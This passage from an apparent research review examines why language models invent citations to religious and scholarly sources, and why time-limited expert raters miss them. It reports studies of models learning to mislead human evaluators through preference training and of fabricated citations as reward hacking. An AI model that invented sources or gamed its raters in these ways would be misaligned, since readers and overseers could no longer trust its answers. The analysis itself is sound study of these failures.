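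Some of Niimi's claims are too strong. Niimi puts the start of near-perfect recall at 1,248 citations, but that is only the citation count of the least-cited paper that the model reproduced almost perfectly. The model still gave the wrong year, journal and pages for a paper with 12,218 citations. Niimi also reports that the more-cited half of the references averaged 1.245 points out of 2 and the less-cited half 0.725. But an invented paper has no citations, so the 17 inventions presumably all fell in the less-cited half. Without them, that half would average about 1.09.

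The correlation is better evidence because it excludes the invented papers. But it comes from one model and one field, and it covers only papers that the model named. The thresholds therefore cannot be applied to responsa, though the general pattern probably can.

### Facts that occur only once

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical reason why even a well-trained model guesses. They consider *arbitrary facts*, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern and so cannot be inferred from one another. The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once in the training data. If the rate for birthdays is 20%, a model should give a false birthday at least about 20% of the time after its first stage of training.

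The reasoning builds on an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads citations drawn at random from a huge library, and 20% of those read so far have appeared only once. The chance that the next citation will be new is then also about 20%. Similarly, the number of references that appear only once in a model's training data indicates how many others are missing from it, though the model may well have memorised the ones that appear once. A *calibrated* model, one whose probabilities match how often things occur in text, still gives specific answers to questions about the missing references, and nearly all of these answers are wrong.

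The full result is:

Error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − d

Here s is the singleton rate, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and d measures how far the model is from being calibrated. The inequality holds with probability of at least 99%. With 20% singletons, 500 possible wrong answers, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum error rate is about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is 90 percentage points, so the formula gives no useful minimum.

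The proof depends on these assumptions:

- Each question has one correct answer, which is random and independent of the other answers.
- There is only one way to write that answer.
- The training text contains no errors.
- People ask about each fact as often as the training text does.

Real text breaks the second and third assumptions, and Kalai and colleagues expect this to raise the error rate. In practice, the result also depends on calibration, because the minimum error rate falls as d, the measure of miscalibration, grows. Models tend to be calibrated after the first stage of training, but later adjustments can undo this.

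In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found in simulations that false statements rose roughly in proportion to the share of facts seen only once in training. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, false statements fell by half in some cases, but the model became less calibrated.

For Quranic verses, the singleton rate must be close to zero, since every verse appears in many copies, translations and commentaries. The formula therefore sets no minimum error rate for them. Models can still get verses wrong for other reasons, such as interference between similar passages.

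An obscure responsum is at the other extreme. Its part and number are close to arbitrary, and the training text may contain them only once (in the book itself) or not at all. People may also ask chatbots about obscure rulings more often than the training text mentions them, which would raise the error rate.

But Kalai and Vempala, two of the researchers behind the theory, have doubted that it explains false references in general. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), they thought that references to books and articles usually occur more than once, so there was no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. This objection is strong for *Igrot Moshe* and its best-known responsa, but much weaker for a minor posek's answer that nobody else cites. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simple counts of the training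 text can predict the error rate of a well-calibrated model. Someone with access to that text would have to do the counting to settle the question for responsa.

Repetition also doesn't make a statement true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2023 version of the theory, a "fact" is anything that belongs to the kind of text the model learns from. If thousands of websites attribute "Seek knowledge, even in China" to al-Bukhari's collection, a model that repeats this makes no error by the theory's standard, though a grader would still mark it as a misattribution.

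### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

The result about singletons applies to a model after its first stage of training. Developers could then train it to decline whenever it lacks a reference. Kalai and colleagues note that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate. They think models keep guessing largely because of how developers score them.

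Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

An abstention scores 0, and the expected score of a guess cannot be less than 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining and is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

Suppose a model is tested on the numbers of 100 responsa. It has learned 60 of them, and its best guess for each of the others has a 5% chance of being right. If it declines to answer the other 40, it scores 60 and gives no false references. If it guesses, it ranks higher, with an average score of 62, but it also gives an average of 38 false references.

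Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false details.

IslamicLegalBench has a similar problem. Elmahjub and colleagues regard declining to answer as fairly responsible behaviour, but their main measure is the share of correct answers, so models get no credit for declining. GPT-5 therefore ranks just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hallucinated less and declined 3.7% of the questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.

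The arithmetic shows what the scores reward, but not how much they affect a finished chatbot's behavior. To measure that, developers would have to train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often each version fabricates sources.

### Questions that presuppose a source

A user who asks "Which responsum permits a dairy meal at Purim?" assumes that one exists. In the training text, a reference usually follows a question like this, so the model is likely to produce one. The model is more likely to answer "no" if the user asks "Has any posek discussed a dairy meal at Purim?"

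In a question with a false premise, Elmahjub and colleagues asked Llama 4 Maverick for the "exactly 8 conditions" that Abu Hanifa set for a *salam* contract, though the expert's list has six. The model listed eight, with a note that the exact eight would need to be checked in Hanafi works but no warning that the number might be wrong.

The required format of an answer can have the same effect. Niimi's prompt required five papers per topic and no explanation, which Niimi thinks effectively ruled out "I don't know". The prompt let the model leave a field blank if it was unsure, but gave no such option for a whole paper. Asking for more examples also implies that more exist, as when WS-DL kept asking Gemini for further verses about falsehood.

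The question may also shape the quotation. *AI the Rabbi?* (2024) considers a user who gives a model the *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard commentary on Orach Chayim, and asks for the relevant passage. The essay's writer, who admits to only a vague understanding of the technology, expects the model to invent a quotation, because invented wording can answer the question directly and the real text seldom does. The essay gives no test results, so this is only an opinion. Still, a grader has good reason to check a quotation from an old book that echoes the user's phrasing.

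### Exact recall and open reasoning

Elmahjub and colleagues found that models did worse on questions that need a book's exact contents than on open reasoning. They attribute this to language models producing text that fits the context instead of looking facts up. But naming a book's author also requires exact recall, and the best models were good at it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 82% to 92% of the questions about a book's school, author or century, but 35% to 47% of the questions about which jurists an author mentions.

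Repetition explains this contrast better than a general weakness in exact recall. A book's author appears wherever people cite the book, while its remarks about another jurist's view of manufacturing contracts may appear only in the book itself. The amount of repetition needed probably depends on the model, since the small Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 21% to 27% of the questions about school, author and century.

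The runs with worked examples also fit the account. Examples show a model what form an answer should take, but they do not supply the contents of another book. They raised or lowered each model's overall share of correct answers by at most about four percentage points.

The good results on open reasoning are harder to interpret. Principles such as avoiding usury or uncertainty recur in many legal works, so models have had many chances to learn them. But some of the gap may come from the marking, because an explanation can be correct in many wordings, while a list of conditions has to match the expert's list. The open tasks also had few questions, with 17 on legal maxims, 12 on analogy and five on comparing schools.

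Nobody counted how often the 38 books occur in the models' training text. A more direct test would use a model whose training text is public and ask the same kind of question about passages that occur in it once, ten times or a thousand times.

### Invention, ignorance and deception

A model is ignorant of a source if it has no reliable information about it, and it can say so without misleading anyone. If it gives a specific source anyway, it is inventing one. This would be knowing deception only if the model had information that the source was false and presented it as real to mislead the reader. A model can also repeat an error from its training text.

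Three simple tests can help to tell these explanations apart. The table gives the results one would expect.

| Explanation | Asking the same question many times | Asking in a new conversation whether the source exists | Making a wrong source cost more than none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error repeated from the training text | The same source each time | It confirms the source | It still gives the source |
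| Invention from ignorance | Sources that vary | Its answers vary | It declines more often, if it can gauge its own uncertainty |
| Knowing deception | The same or different sources | It may deny the source when it gains nothing by lying | It depends on what the deception gains |

In the few repeated trials available, the models seem to have invented their answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the DeepSeek-V3 model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Gemini's false text for verse 2:116 also disappeared when WS-DL kept repeating the request.

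A model's internal activity may still indicate that it is guessing. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers used this activity to partly predict whether an answer was accurate. Such a signal shows uncertainty, but it doesn't show that the model contains information that a source is false. To demonstrate deception, researchers would have to find that information in the model, and then show that the model gave such sources more often when misleading the reader served some goal. None of the religious cases described so far included such a test.

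A model's statements about itself, like GPT-4o's answers to Yılmaz, are poor evidence of whether it had any sign that a source was false. El Ganadi's library assistant admitted its error only after a complaint, and a model is likely to respond to a complaint with an admission whether or not it had any earlier sign of the error. In Alrajeh's study, the models stated high confidence in most of their fabricated citations.

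A developer needs to know which explanation is right to choose a fix, although a grader can mark a citation as false without knowing. Training can teach a model to decline when it has a usable signal of doubt, but a model without one needs the missing text or an outside check.

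## Why expert raters miss false citations when time is short

An expert rater can often tell within seconds whether a ruling is sound but, like anyone else, has to look up its citations to check that they are real. Developers hire experts mainly for their judgement of the law, and a short time limit lets them check few citations. A rater may therefore give a high score to an answer that states the law correctly but cites a passage that does not exist.

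### Judging a ruling and checking its source

Suppose an answer tells a Shafi'i reader that touching his wife cancels his ablution, and cites al-Nawawi's *al-Majmu'*, volume 2, page 190 (a made-up reference). A Shafi'i scholar knows the rule, and knows that al-Nawawi held it and discussed it in that book. But to find out what is on page 190, he still has to open the right edition, as a student would.

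Expertise makes checking faster. A hadith scholar knows which collection to search first, and a rabbi who knew Henkin's writings would have doubted the invented *Eidah HaChareidis* as soon as he saw the title. But someone had to read the responsa to find the faults in the other two Purim citations.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that an invented citation looks just as well supported as a real one to an evaluator who does not check it. The paper adds that most training and evaluation processes leave out checking because it takes a lot of work.

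### A time budget for eight citations

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. An answer has eight citations, and each takes three minutes to look up, so checking them all takes 24 minutes. A rater with ten minutes can check three and has one minute left to read the answer. If two of the eight citations are false and the rater picks three at random, the chance of missing both is:

6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 20/56 ≈ 36%

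The table extends this to other numbers of checks. It assumes that looking up a false citation always exposes it.

| Citations checked | Minutes | Chance of catching at least one | Chance of catching both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 6 | 46% | 4% |
| 3 | 9 | 64% | 11% |
| 4 | 12 | 79% | 21% |
| 5 | 15 | 89% | 36% |
| 6 | 18 | 96% | 54% |
| 7 | 21 | 100% | 75% |
| 8 | 24 | 100% | 100% |

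A rater can mark an answer down after catching one false citation, but must catch both for a developer to know how many are false. With three checks, a rater catches both only 11% of the time.

The *detection rate* is the probability that a rater notices a given false citation. A rater who checks three of eight citations at random has a detection rate of 3/8, or about 38%. Raters in preference training often compare two answers to the same question. If each answer has eight citations and the rater still has ten minutes, the rate falls to 3/16, or about 19%.

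Three minutes is more than enough to check most Quranic verses, but a responsum in a book that the rater does not own can take much longer. Scientific references that are hard to trace are also slow to check. In *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people took about a month to check 2,530 references that a program had failed to match to any known work, roughly 158 each. Independent reviewers double-checked every reference, so this pace is a poor guide to how long an easy lookup takes.

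Newer models can also give raters more to check. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, the same 92 requests for American legal documents. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105. Lesser-known cases are harder to verify, and the newer models also put more citations in each document. The share of invented or mismatched cases fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version, but was 6.57% with GPT-5.1. If models answering religious questions begin to cite more jurists, and more obscure ones, a rater with ten minutes will be able to check a smaller share of the citations.

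### Why real checks may catch less than random ones

Raters rarely choose which citations to check at random. They tend to look up whatever seems odd, which works well if false citations look odder than real ones. Suppose a ruling has eight citations, two of them false, and a rater has time to check three. If the rater is twice as likely at each pick to choose a given false citation as a given accurate one, they will miss both false citations 17% of the time. If they are half as likely to choose the false one, they will miss both 57% of the time.

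A convincing false citation probably looks familiar enough that a rater with little time won't check it. A genuine reference to a minor jurist's manual in an old Cairo edition may look stranger than an invented reference to *Igrot Moshe*, so the rater may use three minutes confirming the genuine one instead.

A hurried rater may also check each citation too superficially, for example by confirming only that the book exists. If such a check catches only half of the false citations it is used on, a rater who checks three citations at random will miss both false ones in the example 65% of the time, instead of 36%.

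In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) examined which quick checks an invented reference can pass, using 100 invented references from papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The table compares three of Ansari's examples with religious ones. The al-Nawawi treatise is made up for illustration, and the other two religious examples come from the Purim case.

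| Quick check | Invented scientific reference that passes | Religious counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Does the title suit the subject? | An article on language models and financial forecasting, in a journal that does not exist | A treatise on ablution that al-Nawawi did not write |
| Is the author well known? | A real team of power engineers, credited with a paper they did not write | Henkin, credited with a book he did not write |
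| Does the number or link lead somewhere? | A valid preprint number that belongs to a different paper | *Igrot Moshe*, Orach Chayim, part 4, no. 64, on electricity |

Ansari classified each reference by a main fault and a secondary one. Two thirds were entirely invented. In 63 cases the secondary fault was a made-up title that suited the field, and in 29 it was a working identifier for an unrelated paper.

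Ansari's procedure gave each reference two codes, so every reference was bound to show more than one kind of fault, which Ansari considers a critical finding. Ansari also coded all the references alone, from a list compiled by GPTZero, which sells detection software. The examples are still useful because they show that a reference can pass any one of these checks and still be false.

### What makes an invention look right

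False citations often carry names that experts respect. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and estimated that the real people credited in invented references had, on average, 68.8% more publications than those credited in comparable real ones. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of published research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the correct conference but the wrong authors. The people listed were all prominent in the field but had published nothing together that year. The congregant in the Purim case respected Feinstein, Henkin and Auerbach in the same way.

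An answer's wording can reassure an expert. Hanafi jurists, for example, distinguish two grades of duty, *fard* and *wajib*, which the other Sunni schools mostly treat as one. A Hanafi examiner who sees the two terms used correctly has some reason to think the answer draws on Hanafi books. But a model can learn this usage from thousands of Hanafi texts without retaining the contents of any particular page.

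A rater who already agrees with the conclusion has less reason to look up the citation. He will want to see who permitted something he believes is forbidden, but may see nothing to investigate in an answer that repeats what he teaches his own students. False citations are therefore probably most likely to go unnoticed when they support correct rulings, though none of the studies described here tested this.

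Finally, no one can know the whole literature, so a posek who has never seen a certain responsum cannot conclude that it does not exist. The same is true even within one scientific field. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports at least one invented reference in 295 of 17,842 papers from three series of language technology conferences. In about two thirds of the 295, the program used for the search had flagged only one or two references as suspicious, while the median paper in the whole collection cited 39 works, so the false references were mostly hidden among real ones. Sakai and colleagues think that only readers who know the cited topic closely would notice them, and that finding them by hand in other areas is nearly infeasible in the time reviewers have, but they did not test any reviewers.

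### Texts that experts know by heart

The main objection to this account is that religious experts memorise far more than scientists do. Many Muslim scholars know the whole Quran and many famous hadith by heart, and would notice a false verse as they read. Talmudists often know the well-studied tractates closely too.

This objection is strong, because a rater can check a citation he knows in seconds. Suppose he has memorised three of the eight citations in the earlier example, all of them accurate verses. Five remain, including the two false ones, and he has time to look up three. The chance that he misses both false citations falls from 36% to 10%.

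But raters cannot catch every error from memory, even in scripture. Working from memory, the WS-DL author caught one of ChatGPT-4o's misquotations, but needed a copy of the Quran to catch another. A rater may also know a verse's words but not its number, or recognise an accurate quotation without checking whether it supports the claim.

False references to the Quran have also reached the public. Imran (2025) reports in *AI has ‘revolutionised’ Islamic learning. Is it coming for scholars next?* that the Muslim Council of Britain learned "the hard way" about relying on AI for Quranic references, through a Friday sermon on its website. People who know the Quran well may notice a false reference quickly, but whoever prepared this sermon did not catch it before publication.

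Memory also helps raters least with obscure rulings, which the fewest experts have memorised and models are more likely to get wrong. Experts learn a text by heart because teachers, preachers and books keep repeating it, and models recall often-repeated texts better for a similar reason.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

The closest experiment on raters with a time limit concerned reading and programming. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after preference training. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of it.)

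In the reading task, 35 evaluators saw a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it chose. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct decisions.

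Wen and colleagues trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model built on judgements of the same kind of task and the other using a reward model built on general chatbot preferences. The table shows the share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted.

| Task | Time limit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
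| Reading, general reward model | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the reading task, someone guessing between the two answers would accept about half of the wrong ones, so the evaluators were only slightly better than chance before the model was trained and worse than chance afterwards. Their effort did not fall. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

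The reading task is relevant to citations because the models made up evidence both before and after training, and evaluators found what they made up after training more convincing. In one example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with quotations that named researchers, dates and sums of money. The evaluator agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason. The evaluators had the passage in front of them, whereas a rater checking a responsum has to find the cited book first.

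Later work casts doubt on the reported effect of training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models judged arguments without seeing the story the question was about. The code also cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the model being trained could not have worked out the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and may have learned to be persuasive instead.

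Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in the general reading setting with the full stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study by Wen and colleagues. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the other two settings or the study with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. They report that Wen and colleagues replied that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges often have to work without the full text.

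The critique makes it uncertain how much ordinary preference training increases this kind of error. It does not change which answers the evaluators accepted, including 41% to 47% of the wrong reading answers before any preference training. But Wen and colleagues had no comparison group with unlimited time, so their figures do not show how many of these errors the time limit caused.

### Invented references in screening and peer review

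The numbers are much larger in scientific publishing, though reviewers there mainly judge the research. Zhao and colleagues searched large indexes for the titles of cited works. Some real references always fail to match, so the researchers used the failure rate from before chatbots became common as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in four collections of papers in 2025.

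They then examined two stages at which someone might have caught such references. The first was moderation at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review. Using records of 30,981 rejected manuscripts, they estimated that 78.8% of nonexistent references got through. Moderators do not audit reference lists. The rate of nonexistent references was about 4.5 times as high in rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones, probably because the rejected manuscripts also had other faults that moderators noticed.

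The second stage was journal publication. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology manuscripts with unmatched references from bioRxiv, a similar website, to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of those references. Some of the references may be to real works that the indexes lack, which a careful reviewer would have been right to leave in, so this is not exactly the rate at which reviewers missed invented references.

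Such figures also do not show whether reviewers checked the references and believed them or never checked them. The NeurIPS papers suggest that often nobody checked. Each had three to five expert reviewers, yet one published reference listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", with a note that the web address would follow. Ansari attributes the reviewers' failure to references that pass several quick checks at once. This reference had a plausible title, but a glance at the author's name would have shown that it was fake.

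Xu and colleagues' survey of researchers supports this reading. Of the 30 who answered as reviewers, 76.7% said they do not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected an invented reference in a submission. The sample is small. People also tend to overstate their diligence, so the true share who check thoroughly may be even lower.

A paid rater told to check citations would probably catch more false ones than a volunteer reviewer with a whole paper to assess. The evidence from peer review is therefore most relevant when raters only have to pick the better answer and can decide for themselves whether to look anything up.

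### No timed test with muftis or rabbis

No published experiment seems to have timed muftis, rabbis or other religious experts as they checked citations. The claim that they miss false citations when time is short is inferred from the arithmetic and from how scientific reviewers and the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study performed.

Religious scholars take little part in this research. *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (2026), a review of programs for hadith study, finds that earlier reviews rarely include the views of Islamic scholars in any depth. *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), which used language models to evaluate Islamic texts written by other models, lists panels of three to five scholars per question as future work.

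When people grade religious answers in these studies, they often have a correct answer to compare them with. In IslamicLegalBench, Elmahjub and colleagues had evaluators take the legal principles, book titles, authors and page numbers from the expert's answer and look for the same points in the model's. In *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), the paper that introduced FiqhQA, a model graded answers against reference answers, and two people for each language checked a sample of 96. Good agreement in such tests shows that people can apply an answer key consistently, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice an invented book without one.

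Religious experts could detect false citations at a higher or lower rate than experts in the other fields. Their memorised texts give them an advantage that Wen and colleagues' evaluators lacked, and checking an answer with eight citations is less work than checking a paper with 39. But a scientific reviewer can search for a title in several large indexes within a minute, while a rabbi may have to find a scanned book and read a page of unpunctuated Hebrew. Researchers could measure the rate by planting known false citations in otherwise sound answers, giving some experts ten minutes and others as long as they want, and counting how many each group reports.

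## How rewarding dense citation can increase fabrication

If raters miss false citations, preference training can lead a model to produce more of them, even though nobody wants that. This can happen in four steps:

1. Raters prefer answers that look well sourced.
2. A reward model trained on their choices learns that more references predict a higher score.
3. Training against the reward model pushes the language model to add references.
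4. Once the language model has used the sources it knows well, more and more of those it adds are false.

There is some evidence for each of the four steps, but no published experiment seems to have tested all four together. A short calculation shows when they would increase fabrication.

### When an extra citation pays

Suppose a citation earns b points if it passes and costs c points if the rater catches it as false. It is false with probability p, and the rater catches a false one with probability d, the detection rate. The chance that it is both false and caught is pd, so adding it changes the expected score by:

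b(1 − pd) − c·pd

This is positive when pd is below b/(b + c). With b = 1 and c = 5, the threshold is 1/6.

Suppose a model can cite three sources for an answer, each with a 5% chance of being false, and can add five more, each with a 60% chance.

| Detection rate | Points for each known source | Points for each added source | Number of citations that scores best | Expected false citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
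| 1 in 10 | +0.97 | +0.64 | 8 | 3.15 |
| 3 in 16 | +0.94 | +0.33 | 8 | 3.15 |
| 3 in 8 | +0.89 | −0.35 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 2 | +0.85 | −0.80 | 3 | 0.15 |

If raters catch one false citation in ten, the five extra sources raise the expected score from 2.9 to 6.1 points and raise the expected number of false citations from 0.15 to 3.15. If raters catch half, each extra source lowers the expected score by 0.8 points, so the model scores best by citing only three. The extra sources break even at a detection rate of about 28%.

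The two middle rows assume a rater who has time for three lookups. This rater catches enough fabrications to make the extra sources lower the expected reward when grading one answer with eight citations, but not when comparing two such answers.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation treats citations as independent, so catching one false citation does not affect the credit for the others. In practice, a rater who catches one might give no credit for any citation in the answer, but the conclusion would be the same. At a detection rate of 10%, eight citations would earn 5.8 points on average and three would earn 3.0. At 50%, eight would earn 1.2 and three would earn 2.8.

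It also assumes a linear reward, in which the tenth citation is worth as much as the first. This matters when the rater's time is fixed. A rater who always checks three citations, however long the list, can catch at most three false ones. With only the three known sources, the expected score is 2.1. Adding five more citations lowers it to 0.9, but adding ten instead raises it to 4.5. Training that changes a model in small steps might never reach the higher score, because the first few additions lower it. Real raters probably also stop giving credit once a list gets long.

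Finally, the model has to respond to expected reward, which it can do without calculating anything because training reinforces whichever sampled answers scored well. But to keep the three good sources and drop the five bad ones, it needs some internal signal of which are guesses. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* found such a signal in one small open model, Tülu-3-8B. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity at each citation separated fabricated from real ones with a score of 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. The model's activity therefore contained information about which citations were fabricated, but the result does not show that the model used it.

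### Do raters prefer more citations?

The main evidence that people reward dense citation comes from ordinary users' votes. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public website where people put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks, then estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning.

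Answers with more citations won more often. The coefficient was 0.209, so an answer one unit higher on the study's normalised scale would beat an otherwise equal answer about 55% of the time. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to compare claims with the cited web pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, irrelevant ones had 0.27, and ones that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Users seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as supporting ones.

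These are correlations, so voters may have preferred citation-heavy answers for some other reason. The chatbots took their citations from web searches, so the result mainly concerns real pages that did not support the claim, rather than invented pages. The voters were also members of the public, who may check citations less than paid experts would.

Researchers grading scientific answers showed a different pattern. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers and another 169 by 31 PhD annotators. Both groups could open the cited sources. The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when its lead over its rival on each feature grew by one standard deviation.

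| Feature of the answer | 102 researchers | 31 PhD annotators |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More varied sources | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More mismatches between the text and the reference list | not measured | −10.1 |

Muftis and rabbis are probably more like these researchers than like the public, so this is a serious objection to the first step. If extra citations are not rewarded, adding a doubtful one brings no benefit. But an invented reference usually names a work that the answer has not already cited, so it increases the variety of sources as well as their number. Hou and colleagues do not report the net effect of adding one new source. The chatbots in each pair also wrote from the same retrieved documents, so they had less need to invent sources.

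The last row supports the idea that raters penalise errors they can see, because they can notice a citation number with no entry in the reference list without opening any sources.

### What a reward model learns about references

The reward model usually cannot look anything up, so it can penalise false citations as the raters do only if it can recognise them from the text. Otherwise it learns to score citations by their average effect on the raters' judgements, whether they are true or false.

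Suppose one in five citations in the rated answers is false, and raters catch half of those. With the same values of b and c, the average citation is worth 1 − 6 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. The reward model therefore gives each of the five added sources 0.4 points, although raters would have taken off 0.8. Catching half of the false citations is enough to discourage adding these sources if raters score every answer, but may not be if a reward model scores the answers instead.

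Developers can collect new ratings after the model's answers change. If an average of 3.15 of every eight citations are now false, a citation is worth −0.18 points on average. A reward model trained on those ratings would discourage all citations, including accurate ones.

The evidence that reward models favor surface features is mainly about length and style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) lists a preference for longer answers, bullet points and jargon, and suggests that length may serve as a proxy for completeness. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an earlier study of training with rubrics, in which 90.2% of the marks were for including something, and answers that met those criteria tended to be longer. A rubric for religious answers that gives a mark for "cites a hadith" would also reward a surface feature.

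Correcting one bias in a reward model can cause another. According to *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favoured wordy answers, while some newer ones overcorrect and penalise them. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when developers correct for length, models may learn to gain reward through flattery or expressed confidence instead. They might also learn to gain it through dense citation, but that is only a guess.

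The few direct tests with citations give mixed results. Hou and colleagues had four language models judge the same pairs of answers that the researchers judged. Skywork, the one trained as a reward model, was 12.8 points less likely to choose the answer with more citations, a much larger effect than among the researchers, though it was more likely to choose answers with varied sources. This is the opposite of what the second step predicts for the number of citations.

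They also damaged some of the reference lists to see whether the judges would notice. When they shuffled the words in titles or changed the years, the judges' preference for the damaged answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points. When they swapped the web links between references, the drop was only 2.0 to 4.0 points and was statistically significant for just two of the four judges. A reader can detect a swapped link only by opening the source, as with the responsum number in the Purim case that led to a ruling on electricity.

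*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* describes a simple scorer that used only the number of citations, their format, and how plausible their authors and journals looked. It rated the finished version of a model above its base version (the model after only the first stage of training) in 86% of pairs. That figure fell to 52% when both answers had the same number of citations, so citation count accounted for nearly all of the preference. But the scorer seems to have been trained on answers labelled by training stage, not on human choices. The result shows that counting citations would favour the finished models, but it doesn't show that human raters' choices train a reward model to count them.

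Developers sometimes use a general language model as the judge instead. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), adding references to authorities made wrong answers to factual questions more persuasive. But on one set of human preferences, the judges' accuracy rose by 8%, perhaps because the reference prompted them to check more carefully. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) reports that adding any citation, real or fabricated, made seven models worse overall at judging claims. Fabricated citations attached to true claims had the largest effect, making the models more likely to reject those claims. Such a judge would be unreliable but would not consistently reward invented sources.

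### What happens to citations during training

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for sounding like a lawyer, without using raters. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length of the answer, and citations had the largest weight.

On 320 new questions, the average number of citations per answer rose about elevenfold, from 0.056 to 0.609. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because answers grew so long that they hit the length limit and broke off before the final "yes" or "no".

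The experiment supports the third step, since rewarding citations led the model to produce more of them within 476 training steps. It leaves the fourth open because Sahoo and Shenk did not look up the cases. In one audit, every case name they extracted from the trained model's answers had a plausible form, and they conclude that checking whether such cases exist requires a case database.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* measured fabrication at different stages of training. It put 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to twelve saved versions of open models, four stages from each of three series. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers. The study checked the citations against databases, then used a language model with web search to review those the databases had not confirmed.

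| Training stage | Citations per answer | Odds that an answer contains a fabricated citation, relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.09–0.26 | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.76–0.91 | 10 |
| After preference training | 1.33–1.39 | 17 |
| Final release | 1.31–1.41 | 17 |

Most of the increase in fabrication came with supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. The models may have learned from the example answers to cite sources without learning the sources themselves. Preference training then raised the number of citations by more than half, and the odds of fabrication rose again. The four steps predict this second increase, but the study only compared models after each stage of training and did not vary the reward, so the reward may not have caused it. The base models rarely cited anything, so their low fabrication rate is not evidence of accuracy.

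Contrary to the study's prediction, fabrication did not rise most on questions about real but obscure sources, where the incentive to guess is strongest. A repeat with fifteen models gave the same result, with an estimate slightly in the opposite direction. Training may therefore instil a general habit of citing, regardless of how likely each source is to be false. If so, a model might not stop at its three good sources when detection improves, although the calculation assumes it would.

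A second experiment in the study is the best evidence for the fourth step. The same models answered the same questions with different instructions. For those past the base stage, the share of answers with a fabricated citation was:

- 34% with no extra instruction
- 45% when the prompt asked for a longer answer but did not mention sources
- 74% when it asked for at least two citations

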